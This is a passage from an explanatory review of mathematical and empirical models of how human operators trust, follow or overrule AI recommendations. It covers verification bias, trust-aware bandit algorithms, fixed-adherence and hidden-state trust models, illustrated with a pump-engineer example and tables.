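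Her belief is easiest to update as odds, the chance that the assistant is better divided by the chance that it is worse. A belief of 60% gives odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. When she checks whether a recommendation was right, Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the probability of that result from a better assistant divided by its probability from a worse one. A better assistant is right 90% of the time and a worse one 60%, so each right recommendation she verifies multiplies her odds by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, and each wrong one multiplies them by 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

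| What happens | What she learns | Odds | Belief that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.50 | 60% |
| Assistant says stop; inspection finds a fault | It was right | 2.25 | 69% |
| Assistant says leave running; she does | Nothing | 2.25 | 69% |
| Assistant says stop; inspection finds no fault | It was wrong | 0.56 | 36% |
| She suspects a fault, assistant does not; inspection finds none | It was right | 0.84 | 46% |
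| Both suspect a fault; inspection finds one | It was right | 1.27 | 56% |

After the false alarm, her belief falls below 50%, so she stops the next pump on her own suspicion, although the assistant advises against it. After two correct recommendations, her belief rises back above 50% and she follows the assistant again.

### Overruling a better assistant forever

This switching may never end, even if the assistant is the better kind. Suppose 20 of 100 pumps have faults, and the assistant correctly recommends stopping 18 of them but also recommends stopping 8 healthy pumps. If she always follows it, she inspects only those 26 pumps. She sees 18 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, but never learns that it was right to leave the other 72 healthy pumps running. Her odds that it is the better kind are multiplied by 1.5 eighteen times and by 0.25 eight times, so they shrink by a factor of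 about 44, even though it was right about 90% of the pumps.

In practice, she would stop following the assistant as soon as her belief fell below 50%. She would then inspect the pumps she suspected herself, about 35 in every 100. These include many that the assistant wanted to leave running, so she would see that it was right about 90% of the time, and her belief would soon rise again. She would then go back to following it, and the cycle would repeat.

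de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that, under such conditions, the supervisor's belief keeps crossing the same level however many cases she sees. She never ignores the machine completely, but she regularly overrules it. As ESMT Berlin (2023), their business school, explains, someone who keeps overriding an algorithm may not be showing the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues studied. The engineer bears the assistant no ill will and gives its errors no more than their proper weight as evidence.

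### Wrongly adopting a worse one

Now suppose an earlier check has removed most of the healthy pumps, so 80% of the rest are faulty. Stopping a pump means an expensive rebuild, so she wants at least an 80% chance of a fault before she does it. This time she has the worse assistant. Out of 100 pumps, it recommends stopping 48 of the 80 faulty ones and 8 of the 20 healthy ones. If she follows it, she sees that it was right about 48 of the 56 pumps she stopped, but she doesn't see the 32 faults it missed.

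| 100 pumps, while she follows the assistant | Better assistant, 20% of pumps faulty | Worse assistant, 80% of pumps faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 90% | 60% |
| Recommendations she sees checked | 26 | 56 |
| Share of those that are right | 69% | 86% |
| Change in her odds that it is better | Divided by about 44 | Multiplied by about 4,300 |

The worse assistant looks good mainly because most of the pumps it picks would have been faulty anyway. The longer she follows it, the more confident she becomes that it is better than she is. But a run of early false alarms could instead push that confidence below 50%. She would then follow her own judgment, discover some of the faults the assistant missed, and correctly conclude that it was worse.

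For these two kinds of assistant, which error is possible depends on how common faults are:

| Share of pumps with faults | If the assistant is better | If the assistant is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 28% | She hesitates forever | She learns that it is worse |
| About 28% to 70% | She learns that it is better | She learns that it is worse |
| Above about 70% | She learns that it is better | She may conclude that it is better |

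(The table assumes that, at each level, inspections cost enough for her choice to depend on whom she believes.)

de Véricourt and Gurkan also considered a supervisor who mistrusts machines and always gives her own judgment some extra weight. As long as this weight is neither very small nor very large, the same two failures occur. Mistrust changes how sure she has to be before she follows the machine, but she still sees outcomes only when she acts.

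### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's supervisor revises her belief only after acting, so she overlooks the information in recommendations she never verifies. When 20% of pumps are faulty, the better assistant recommends stopping 26 pumps in every 100 and the worse one 44. An engineer who knew those rates could tell which assistant she had by counting its recommendations, without inspecting any pumps. If she also updated her belief on every "leave running" recommendation, she would eventually learn the truth in both examples. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* describes her failure to do this as part of a *verification bias*. Experiments would have to test whether people share this bias, and a real engineer might well not know how often a good assistant should recommend stopping a pump.

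The supervisor also chooses whatever seems best for the case at hand and never acts just to gather information. That is reasonable for a doctor, who can't biopsy people who seem healthy just to test a machine, but the engineer can inspect some pumps at random, whatever the assistant recommends. She would learn more from a small random sample than from any number of inspections chosen by the assistant. Suppose she has the worse assistant from the second example and inspects 20 random pumps. The assistant would typically be right on about 12 of them and wrong on about 8. If she judged it on those pumps alone, her odds that it was the better assistant would fall by a factor of about 500.

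The model also makes the supervisor's job easier by assuming that she knows exactly how accurate each kind of assistant would be, that she applies Bayes' rule perfectly, and that the assistant never changes. Participants in the ship and three-task experiments did not learn this way. People who react strongly to recent errors might switch between following and overruling the assistant more often than the model's supervisor, and people who rarely update their beliefs might not switch at all.

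### What each failure does to the calibrated-trust loop

When an operator sees no outcomes, her trust still affects what she does, but she cannot learn from the results whether the assistant was right. Her trust stays near its starting level or follows a substitute, such as how often the assistant agrees with her. It can be well calibrated if its starting level happened to match the assistant's reliability, but if it didn't, more experience will not correct it. This contradicts the prediction that believed reliability moves towards true reliability as the record grows, if "the record" means the whole track record. If it means only the outcomes she has observed, the prediction does not apply to her. In the experiments, people's reliance responded to accuracy again when they received feedback after each conversation, or even a single overall accuracy figure.

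An engineer's choices can decide which outcomes she sees. If she follows the assistant, she sees outcomes only for the pumps it tells her to stop. She keeps getting evidence about the assistant, but the sample is biased, and more outcomes of the same kind do not correct the bias. This problem comes from using the assistant, whereas Lee and See described operators who distrust a machine, stop using it, and so learn nothing more about it.

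The same problem would affect an engineer who never thinks about kinds of assistant and just applies the counting rule to the outcomes she sees. If she kept following the assistant in each of the two examples, her believed reliability would settle at 69% for the one that is right 90% of the time and at 86% for the one that is right 60% of the time. She would trust the worse assistant more, even though she had counted every outcome she saw correctly. A researcher with the full track records would call her badly calibrated, but one with only the plant's inspection reports would find her estimates exactly right.

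## How does the bandit model link trust to departures from recommendations?

An operator's choices also limit what her assistant can learn. If it recommends a new pump schedule and the operator runs her usual one, neither of them finds out how the new schedule would have worked. In Cai and Zhang's (2024) model of this problem, the *trust-aware bandit*, the probability that an operator follows a recommendation equals her current trust, which depends on what the assistant has recommended so far. The model therefore has a rule for turning a level of trust into a choice, which the calibrated-trust account lacks. The paper uses theorems and a simulation to show what would follow if people behaved this way, but it has no human data to test whether they do.

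In a *bandit problem*, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Each choice earns a reward and gives some information about the chosen option, so a good strategy has to balance trying unfamiliar options against using the one that looks best. Researchers judge a strategy by its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Regret is *sublinear* if the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, which means the strategy eventually learns to choose well.

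In the classic bandit problem, the action an algorithm chooses is always carried out. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) drops this assumption. Its running example is an algorithm that recommends treatments to patients who may not take them. The paper shows that naive ways of using information about compliance can lose the guarantee of sublinear regret. In Cai and Zhang's model, compliance also changes over time in response to the recommendations.

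### How trust sets the chance of following

Suppose the assistant recommends one of four overnight pump schedules, A to D, every evening, and the reward is the energy saved. The engineer follows the recommendation with a probability equal to her trust. Otherwise she chooses a schedule by her *own policy*, which in this example means picking C or D with equal probability. She also has a *trust set*, the options that she approves of the assistant recommending. Suppose this contains C and D too. Her trust is then

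trust = (1 + recommendations from her trust set) ÷ (2 + all recommendations)

Before the first recommendation, this gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The table shows her trust over six evenings. Its last column shows what the counting rule would give if she started at 50% with p = q = 1 and counted successes instead. To keep the comparison simple, suppose she happens to carry out all six recommendations and so sees how each one turns out.

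| Evening | Schedule recommended | In her trust set? | Saved energy? | Trust in the bandit model | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | A | No | Yes | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | B | No | Yes | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | C | Yes | No | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | D | Yes | Yes | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | C | Yes | No | 57% | 57% |
| 6 | C | Yes | No | 63% | 50% |

Schedules A and B both saved energy, but recommending them halved her trust. Schedule C failed three times, and her trust rose each time.

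Her own choices sometimes match the recommendation, so her adherence rate can be higher than her trust. If the assistant recommends C on the seventh evening, she runs it with a probability of about 81% (62.5% plus half of the remaining 37.5%). If it recommends A, which she never chooses herself, the probability is 62.5%.

The assistant in the model can tell these cases apart because, each round, it observes both which schedule she ran and whether she was following the recommendation or using her own policy. A real assistant would usually see only the schedule. It could still track how often her choices match its recommendations, but changes in trust would be harder to detect that way. If she would choose the recommended schedule half the time anyway, a change in trust affects the matching rate only half as much as it would if she never chose that schedule on her own.

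### Agreement instead of accuracy

The trust rule does not include the reward. Suppose the assistant recommends D 100 times, and D is the best schedule every time. An engineer who favours C and D ends up with trust of 101 ÷ 102, or 99%, while a colleague who favours A and B sees the same record and ends up with 1 ÷ 102, or 1%. The first engineer would also reach 99% if the assistant had recommended C 100 times and C had wasted energy every night.

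Trust in this model therefore measures how often the assistant has agreed with the operator. Cai and Zhang describe trust as evolving with the quality of the recommended policy, but that description is accurate only if the options the operator favours are also the good ones. In their simulation, the trust set contains the best two of ten options. In the example behind their first theorem, it contains only the best option, so a recommendation raises trust exactly when it is right. The operator's trust in that example responds as though she knew which option was best, yet she chooses a worse one half the time when she decides for herself.

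The trust rule has the same form as the one Guo and Yang fitted to people's trust ratings, but they counted a "success" when the detector was right, so their data do not support counting agreement instead. The closest human evidence is from Lu and Yin, who found that people relied more on an assistant that had agreed with them, but that agreement had no significant overall effect on people who knew the assistant's accuracy. An engineer who can read the energy bill each morning is more like the people who knew the accuracy.

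*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a bandit framework to measure miscalibration as the reward that a human-AI team loses by following wrong opinions. By that measure, the engineer who follows 99% of recommendations to run a wasteful schedule is badly calibrated, even though her trust is exactly what Cai and Zhang's formula gives.

### Why exploring loses trust

Many bandit algorithms use an *upper confidence bound* (UCB), an optimistic estimate of how good each option could be. In Cai and Zhang's version, an option's score is

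score = average reward so far + 2 × √(log H ÷ N)

where H is the total number of rounds, N is the number of times the operator has carried out the option, and log is the natural logarithm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the score cannot exceed 1. The algorithm always recommends the option with the highest score. An option that nobody has tried much gets a large bonus, so the algorithm recommends it until there is enough evidence to rule it out. With a million rounds, the bonus is 1 after about 55 tries and falls to 0.1 after about 5,500.

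This works well when the operator does whatever the algorithm recommends, but in the trust-aware model it can fail badly. The engineer runs C and D on her own initiative, so the assistant soon has plenty of data about them and their bonuses shrink. It then recommends A and B to learn more about them, and each recommendation lowers her trust. She follows fewer recommendations as a result, so A and B remain largely untested, their bonuses stay high, and the assistant keeps recommending them.

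Suppose half of the first 150 recommendations came from her trust set, so her trust is 50%, and the assistant then recommends only schedules A and B for the rest of a million rounds. Her trust falls roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ the number of rounds, so she would almost stop running A and B, following only about 670 of those recommendations. If A and B each save 0.1 less than her favourites, that is far too few for the algorithm to rule them out, even after a million rounds.

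Cai and Zhang's first theorem proves that this can happen. Their example has 260 options, and the best gives twice the reward of any other. The operator trusts only recommendations of the best option. When she uses her own policy, she chooses the best option half the time and one of the others half the time, so she earns three quarters of the maximum on average.

The proof tracks the running total of her trust, which equals the expected number of recommendations she follows. In an early phase, when the algorithm has little data, at least three inferior options tie with the best one for the highest score. The algorithm chooses among tied options at random, so it recommends the best option at most a quarter of the time, and her trust falls to a third or less. After that, with high probability, it never recommends the best option again. Her trust keeps falling, and over H rounds she is likely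 to follow at most a constant multiple of log² H recommendations.

She therefore makes nearly all her decisions alone and loses a quarter of the best reward each time. Her total regret is at least of order H ÷ √(log H), which is almost proportional to the number of rounds, H. Doubling the rounds from 10 million to 20 million multiplies this bound by about 1.96. A well-behaved bandit algorithm has regret of order √H, which grows by a factor of only 1.41 when the rounds double. The theorem shows that the usual guarantee no longer holds for a UCB assistant. Because it concerns a worst case, it does not show that every operator would lose trust in one.

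An assistant that explores can also lose users. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) models users who may leave for good when dissatisfied. In the simplest case, where all users are the same type, a UCB-based algorithm still achieves regret of order √T over T users. New users can replace those who leave in that model, but Cai and Zhang's assistant must keep working with the same operator.

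### A remedy in two stages

Cai and Zhang's solution is to find out which recommendations raise the operator's trust, and then recommend only those options.

In stage one, the assistant recommends each of the K options 2m times in a row, where m is 30K³ log H. It ignores the rewards and records only how often the operator follows. If an option is in her trust set, her trust rises as the assistant repeats it, so she follows more often in the second half of its 2m recommendations than in the first, whereas she follows less often in the second half if the option is outside the set.

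The size of this change depends on the earlier options. If none of them were in her trust set, her trust is already close to zero. Another option outside the set can hardly lower it, but one inside the set raises it noticeably, so the assistant keeps the option only if it sees a clear rise. If all the earlier options were in her trust set, her trust is close to 100% and cannot rise much, so the assistant keeps the option unless it sees a clear fall. In other cases, it keeps the option if she followed more often in the second half. The first option has no earlier history, so the assistant only checks whether she followed it often enough.

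In stage two, the assistant uses the UCB rule again but recommends only the options that passed stage one. If that stage identified her trust set correctly, every new recommendation increases her trust, and the probability that she departs from a recommendation shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The assistant can then explore the options in that set without losing her cooperation.

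To see how much is lost, Cai and Zhang split the regret in each round into two parts:

expected loss = trust × (best reward − reward of recommended option) + (1 − trust) × (best reward − average reward of her own policy)

The engineer's expected loss has two parts, the loss from following a poor recommendation and the loss from using her own judgment when she does not follow. Ordinary bandit theory deals only with the first. Suppose the best schedule saves 0.5, the assistant recommends one that saves 0.4, and the engineer's own policy saves 0.3 on average. If her trust is 60%, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.14. More than half of it comes from the recommendations she does not follow.

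Adding up these losses over all the rounds, Cai and Zhang prove that the total regret of their two-stage algorithm is at most of order

√(KH log H) + K⁴ log² H

The first term is the usual loss from learning which option is best. The second is the loss from learning about the operator, including the time needed to rebuild her trust. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do better than order √(KH) in the worst case, which is the same limit as when people follow every recommendation. When H is large enough, the first term dominates and the algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. In that sense, distrust does not make the problem harder in the long run. The algorithm also needs no advance information about the operator's trust, trust set or own policy.

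### Ten options in simulation

Cai and Zhang tested the algorithm in a simulation with ten options, whose average rewards rose in steps of 0.05 from 0.05 for option 1 to 0.50 for option 10. The simulated operator's trust set contained options 9 and 10, and under her own policy she chose between them with equal probability.

Averaged over 100 runs, the regret of the ordinary UCB algorithm grew in proportion to time, and in a typical run the operator's trust fell rapidly to near zero. With the two-stage algorithm, trust stayed high after an initial period. The two-stage algorithm performed about as well as ordinary UCB did with an operator who followed every recommendation.

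This operator had little to gain from advice because her own policy earned 0.475 on average, only 0.025 less than the best option. The ordinary algorithm's losses grew steadily because it could not help her close that 5% gap. The simulation used the same rules for trust and choice as the theorems, so it illustrates the mathematics but provides no evidence about how a real operator would react.

### How long stage one takes

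Stage one lasts 2mK rounds, which equals 60K⁴ log H. Its length grows with the fourth power of the number of options, K, so it quickly becomes very long as K increases.

| Options | Total rounds | Rounds in stage one | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 8,842 | 88% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 55,953 | 56% |
| 5 | 1 million | 518,000 | 52% |
| 10 | 1 million | 8.3 million | Does not finish |
| 10 | 10 million | 9.7 million | 97% |
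| 10 | 1 billion | 12.4 million | 1.2% |

An engineer who receives ten recommendations a day would take about 2,600 years to receive 9.7 million. A popular website could make that many in a day, but they would go to many different people, and the model describes one person's trust.

The stage is so long partly because trust depends on the whole history. By the time the assistant reaches the tenth option, it has made nine blocks of recommendations, and one more block hardly changes the average. Suppose only one of the first nine options was in the operator's trust set and the tenth is not. She follows about 10.8% of recommendations in the first half of the tenth block and 10.3% in the second. The assistant needs roughly 100,000 recommendations in each half to detect that fall reliably. Cai and Zhang say it is unclear whether distrust makes the K⁴ term unavoidable or whether the term comes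 from their algorithm and proof.

Stage one also leaves the operator with little trust. The assistant has recommended every option equally often, so her trust is the share of options in her trust set, which is 20% in the simulated set-up. If the run lasts 10 million rounds, stage two is so short that her trust reaches only 23% by the end. Over the whole run, she loses almost as much as if she had no assistant.

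During stage one, her expected losses are about 239,000, compared with 242,000 if she had made the same decisions alone. To reach 90% trust, she would need eight times as many rounds as stage one takes. If stage one is as long as the written algorithm specifies, her trust would pass 50% only in a run of about 16 million rounds or more. For trust to stay high after the initial period, the simulation must therefore have run for longer than that or used a shorter first stage.

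Trust would recover much faster if old recommendations counted less. *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025) models drivers who receive route advice and uses a recency-weighted average of the recommendations they have accepted. Under a simple delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05, 41 welcome recommendations in a row would raise trust from 20% to 90%.

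The guarantee of near-optimal regret requires even more rounds. Ignoring constant factors, the first term of the bound is larger than the second only when the number of rounds, H, exceeds K⁷ log³ H, where K is the number of options. With ten options, that is about 170 billion rounds. A designer could skip stage one by asking the engineer which schedules she favours.

### When the best option is outside the trust set

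The remedy also depends on the operator already favouring an optimal option. Suppose we change the simulation so that her trust set and own policy contain options 8 and 9. In stage one, the assistant correctly finds that recommending option 10 lowers her trust, and discards that option. In stage two, it can steer her from option 8 to the better option 9, but she still loses 0.05 in every round, so her regret grows in proportion to time.

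In a run of 10 million rounds, the engineer would carry out option 10 about 200,000 times during stage one, which would give the assistant ample evidence that it was better. But the algorithm doesn't use the rewards from those rounds, and the engineer doesn't either, because her trust set never changes. A real engineer who had run a schedule 200,000 times and saved more energy with it would presumably come to favour it.

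No order of recommendations would solve this problem. Suppose the assistant recommends her favourites for the first s rounds and option 10 for the rest. Her trust at a later round h is about s ÷ h, so she carries out option 10 about s × log(H ÷ s) times. That number is largest when s is about 37% of H, and she then carries out option 10 in about 37% of all rounds. No other order does better in the long run, so if she never chooses the best option herself, every algorithm has regret proportional to time.

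*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) describes a similar difficulty. A recommender that gives only advice its users have learned to follow may be unable to recommend the best option. But the users are still learning, so they may later follow a recommendation they would ignore today.

### Models in which compliance depends on something else

Cai is continuing this work with a grant that runs from August 2025 to July 2028. The grant's first line of research is to develop trust-aware procedures, according to its US National Science Foundation award record, *Robust Data-Driven Decision-Making*. Other researchers have proposed models with different assumptions about compliance.

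In *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026) assume that people's responses to each recommendation are unknown but fixed. Their algorithm chooses the recommendation with the best expected result after allowing for those responses. For example, if a driver always accelerates harder than advised, the algorithm may do best to recommend gentler acceleration. Because responses are fixed in this model, exploring cannot damage future compliance.

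In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) model a patient's adherence as depending on past recommendations and whether she followed them. Following advice might tire her or help her form a habit, and these effects fade with time. Their algorithm has regret of order √T over T days, up to logarithmic factors, but it relies on patients reporting their level of engagement each day. They tested it on synthetic patients based on data from a trial of a programme to reduce sitting at work.

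The model closest to Cai and Zhang's is in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026). A construction worker follows advice to take a break with a probability equal to her trust, as in the bandit model, but her trust responds to her health. If the system recommends a break and her health is poor afterwards, she concludes that the warning was justified and trusts the system more. If her health is good, she trusts it less.

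This rule uses outcomes, but it can lower trust in advice that works. Suppose a worker is advised to take a break, and she will recover if she does and get worse if she does not. Under the rule, her trust falls if she follows the advice and feels well, and rises if she ignores it and feels ill. Mollabagher and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation, so whether workers react this way is still unknown.

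## Which model of departures from advice fits people best?

The bandit model's central rule is that an operator follows a recommendation with a probability equal to her trust. The rule comes from research on people who work with robots. Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits*, call it widely recognised in that field and cite two papers. One paper assumes the rule and the other fits a different curve to people's decisions, so neither shows that people behave according to the rule.

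Other models explain departures from advice differently. Of those described below, only a model with hidden trust states has outperformed alternatives at predicting when people accept an AI's advice, and it was not compared with the bandit model.

### Where the rule came from

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) is the paper that assumes the rule. In two experiments, 54 people searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, an AI agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first, which protected the participant but took time. The planning software used the bandit model's rule for following advice, and modelled the person's own choice as depending on how much she values safety and time.

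In this model, trust rises when the recommended action turns out at least as well as the alternative, judged by the operator's own priorities. In the bandit model, trust depends only on whether she approves of the recommended option. The experiments give some support to the idea that agreement builds trust. When the agent began with no good estimate of people's priorities, learning and adopting them raised trust but left the team's objective performance unchanged. When it began with a good estimate, adopting each person's priorities made no clear difference.

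An operator who distrusts an assistant might also do the opposite of what it recommends. *ToP-ToM* (2023) contrasts this "reverse psychology" with the "disuse" that the bandit model assumes, in which she ignores the advice and chooses for herself. Suppose the engineer's trust is 30% and, without advice, she would choose the recommended one of two schedules half the time. Under disuse, she runs it 65% of the time (30% plus half of the other 70%). Under reverse psychology, she runs it only when she follows the advice, which is 30% of the time.

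Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) learned their rule from data in the other paper, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. They had 222 people watch videos of a robot clearing bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Participants could let the robot continue or step in, and they rated their trust after each object. The model uses an S-shaped curve to convert trust into the probability that a person steps in, which also depends on the object.

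Trust alone does not determine how often a person should intervene, because the points at stake differed between objects. Intervening scored nothing. The robot earned 3 points for moving the glass successfully and lost 9 for breaking it, so letting it continue was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 75%. For the can, which earned 2 points or lost 4, the threshold was 67%. A bottle earned 1 point and lost nothing, so it had no threshold. Someone who thought the robot would succeed 70% of the time should therefore have stopped it only at the glass.

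Chen and colleagues then tested a robot that moved the bottles first to build trust. People intervened significantly less with it than with one that started with the glass.

### A fixed chance of following

The simplest alternative model leaves out trust. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) assume that a person follows each recommendation with a fixed probability θ and otherwise acts as she did before. They do not model why she departs from advice, because the algorithm usually has no access to her reasons.

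Even this simple model changes what an assistant should recommend. Their main example has five states, but its arithmetic fits a pump that the engineer has to restart. Her usual method is worth 50 points. A new method is worth 55, but has two unfamiliar steps. If she takes the first and then does the second from habit, she damages the pump and scores −45. Her expected score when the assistant recommends the new method is

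θ² × 55 + θ(1 − θ) × (−45) + (1 − θ) × 50

| Chance of following each step (θ) | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 50% | 27.5 |
| 90% | 45.5 |
| 95% | 50 |
| 100% | 55 |

The new method is the best decision, but recommending it makes the operator worse off unless she follows the advice more than 95% of the time. Below that rate, the assistant should recommend her usual method. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence rate between 0 and 1, there are problems in which ignoring partial adherence can cause arbitrarily large losses. Partial adherence can also help. In a variant where mixing new and habitual steps gives the best result, following the advice half the time yields 77.5 points.

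A fixed θ implies that the engineer would follow an assistant equally often after 100 successes and after 100 failures, which contradicts the prediction that adherence changes with trust. It is more useful as a baseline than as a description of people. If a model with changing trust does not predict her decisions better than her average rate of adherence does, including trust does not improve the predictions.

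### Trust inferred from behaviour

Researchers use hidden-state models to infer trust, which they cannot observe directly, from a series of decisions. The model in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) has three parts: the probability that a person starts in each trust state, the probability of moving between states after each case, and the probability of accepting advice in each state.

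The researchers fitted the model to data from 245 people who judged whether 20 strangers each earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right about 15 of the 20, and participants learned after each case whether their own decision was correct. A correct decision earned 10 points, while a wrong one lost 5 points in one group and 20 in the other. The model fitted best with three states.

The hidden-state model's competitors included three standard machine-learning methods, a model with an explicit equation for trust, and a cost-benefit model. The cost-benefit model is close to the calibrated-trust account, because in it a person estimates the AI's accuracy from its record, giving recent outcomes more weight, and accepts advice more often when accepting looks more profitable. The hidden-state model best predicted the decisions of people whose data had not been used to fit it. The model with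 the trust equation sometimes matched it on the group's average behaviour but did significantly worse on individuals.

The comparison somewhat favored the hidden-state model, which used people's backgrounds and the details of each case. The cost-benefit model used only the AI's record and the size of the penalty. It left out the person's own view of each case, so its worse fit does not show that people's beliefs about the AI's reliability are unimportant.

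Recommendations that people rejected still affected their later trust. People in the middle state were less likely to fall to the lowest state after a right recommendation than after a wrong one, by 11.5 percentage points if they had accepted the recommendation and 9 points if they had rejected it. People in the highest state learned mainly from advice they had accepted. They were more likely to stay in that state after a right recommendation than after a wrong one, by 14.9 points if they had accepted the recommendation but only 0.9 points if they had rejected it.

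One result conflicts with the calibrated-trust account. People in the lowest state were 23 points less likely to move up to the middle state after accepting a right recommendation than after accepting a wrong one. One explanation is that the states do not measure trust well. Li and colleagues did not ask participants how much they trusted the AI. They labelled the states low, medium and high according to how often people in them accepted its advice, so "high trust" predicts high adherence by definition. Even if the model forecasts behaviour well, that does not show that trust causes the behaviour.

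Some hidden-state models include influences other than trust. In the model in *When To Seek Help* (2024), whether a person relies on a robot depends on task complexity as well as on whether trust is high or low. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (2023), Williams, Yuh and Jain used data from 340 people to fit a model with high and low levels of both trust and self-confidence.

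### Declining out of self-interest

An operator may fully trust an assistant's knowledge and still reject a recommendation because following it would mainly benefit other people. Research on *incentivised exploration* studies this problem. Mansour and Slivkins (2015) explain in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* that each person wants to use the best option known so far, but would prefer that earlier people had tried the alternatives. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) introduces the standard set-up, in which the recommender can advise people but cannot force them to comply.

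Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, give an example that fits two new pump schedules, E and F. Schedule E saves a fixed but unknown amount, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Schedule F has a 40% chance of saving 1 every night and otherwise saves nothing. A different engineer is on duty each night, and each wants to save as much as possible on her own shift. The first chooses E, because its expected saving is 0.5 and F's is 0.4.

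Suppose E saves 0.6. Later engineers would benefit if someone tested F, but an engineer who knew E's saving would expect to lose 0.2 by testing it. The second engineer doesn't know E's saving, so the assistant can recommend F to her whenever E saved less than 0.8. When she hears "F", she can infer only that E saved between 0 and 0.8, which averages 0.4. F's expected saving is also 0.4, so she loses nothing on average by following the recommendation. If E saved more than 0.8, the assistant can get the third engineer to test F by giving her the same recommendation she would hear if F had already proved better.

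The scheme fails if engineers have information that the assistant doesn't know they have. Suppose each engineer has a 50% chance of having privately heard all the earlier results. Those who know that E saved 0.6 will refuse F. Chakarov and colleagues show that the assistant then cannot test F using only recommendations that every engineer would want to follow, but it can if it sends other kinds of messages.

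In the standard theory, an engineer rejects a recommendation because of what she expects to gain that night. In the bandit model, unwelcome recommendations also make her less likely to follow the next one, even if it is in her interest. The two could look alike in a record of overrides, because engineers override experimental recommendations in both. But each person in the standard theory decides only once, so the theory does not predict how one operator's behaviour changes as the assistant's track record grows. It is also based on proofs, with no human data.

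### The assumptions side by side

| Model | What moves trust | How old evidence fades | Does self-confidence matter? | Does ignored advice still teach? | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (Cai and Zhang) | Whether she approves of the recommended option | It never fades | No | Yes, even if she never sees the outcome | None |
| Disuse with outcomes (Bhat and Shi) | Whether the advice was at least as good for her as the alternative | It never fades | No | Yes, if she sees the outcome | 54 people, but the rule for following was assumed |
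| Fixed adherence (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet) | Nothing | No evidence is used | No | No | None; tested in simulation |
| Hidden states (Li and colleagues) | Whether the last recommendation was right, whether she followed it, and the task | It survives only through her current state | Not in this version, but in that of Williams and colleagues | Yes, but less if her trust is high | 245 people, tested against rivals |
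| Self-interest (Chakarov and colleagues) | Trust plays no part; she compares expected rewards | Each person decides once | No | Not applicable | None |

Hidden-state models have the best evidence for predicting decisions. They are also consistent with experiments in which recent outcomes, the task and self-confidence all affected what people did. However, they can fit almost any pattern of movement between states, so a good fit explains little about why people move. Probabilities estimated with one assistant also may not apply to another.

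The bandit model makes much more specific predictions, but several of them look wrong for people who see outcomes. Lu and Yin's results on agreement, for example, seem to contradict one of them. The model fits better when people see no outcomes and can judge the assistant only by how often it agrees with them.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* also combines trust with a bandit algorithm, but it is not in the table because it answers a different question. Its algorithm takes the details of each case and the opinions of the person and the AI as input, estimates the best answer, and marks each opinion as one to trust or not. On data from three earlier studies, decisions based on these marks earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants did. Those participants never saw the marks, and the paper says that testing people's states of trust is not its goal. The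 method might find that the engineer should have followed 60 of 100 recommendations, but it would not predict how many she will follow.

### How long does a bad run last?

The models also disagree about how quickly an operator comes back. Suppose the engineer starts with 50% trust and the assistant makes 100 recommendations of a kind that lowers it. Under the bandit model's counting rule, her trust falls to 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%. If the assistant then makes only recommendations that raise trust, it needs n of them to bring her back to one half, where

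(1 + n) ÷ (102 + n) = 1/2

so n is 100. Under a delta rule, the distant past hardly matters. The table uses learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, which are typical of the slow and fast rates that Strickland and colleagues fitted, and their two-speed rule with a threshold of 30 points.

| Rule | Recommendations needed after a bad run of 100 | After a bad run of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 100 | 1,000 |
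| Delta, learning rate 0.03 | 22 | 23 |
| Delta, learning rate 0.35 | 2 | 2 |
| Two-speed | 2 | 2 |

Those learning rates describe how people's estimates of an aid's reliability change after right and wrong answers. Nobody fitted them to adherence, or to recommendations that people merely approved or disapproved of. If they also apply in those cases, the bandit model greatly overestimates how long a bad start makes an operator less likely to follow her assistant's recommendations.

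It might seem that an operator who forgets so quickly would also rescue the standard bandit algorithm, which loses her trust by recommending unfamiliar options. She would not, because the algorithm never gives her anything better to remember. During an unbroken run of distrusted recommendations, her trust under the counting rule is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. The expected number that she follows is the sum of these fractions, which grows without limit but only logarithmically. Under a delta rule with learning rate α, her trust is multiplied by 1 − α each time, so the sum is at most

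0.5 ÷ α

| Distrusted recommendations in a row | Expected number followed, counting | Delta, 0.03 | Delta, 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | 15.9 | 1.4 |
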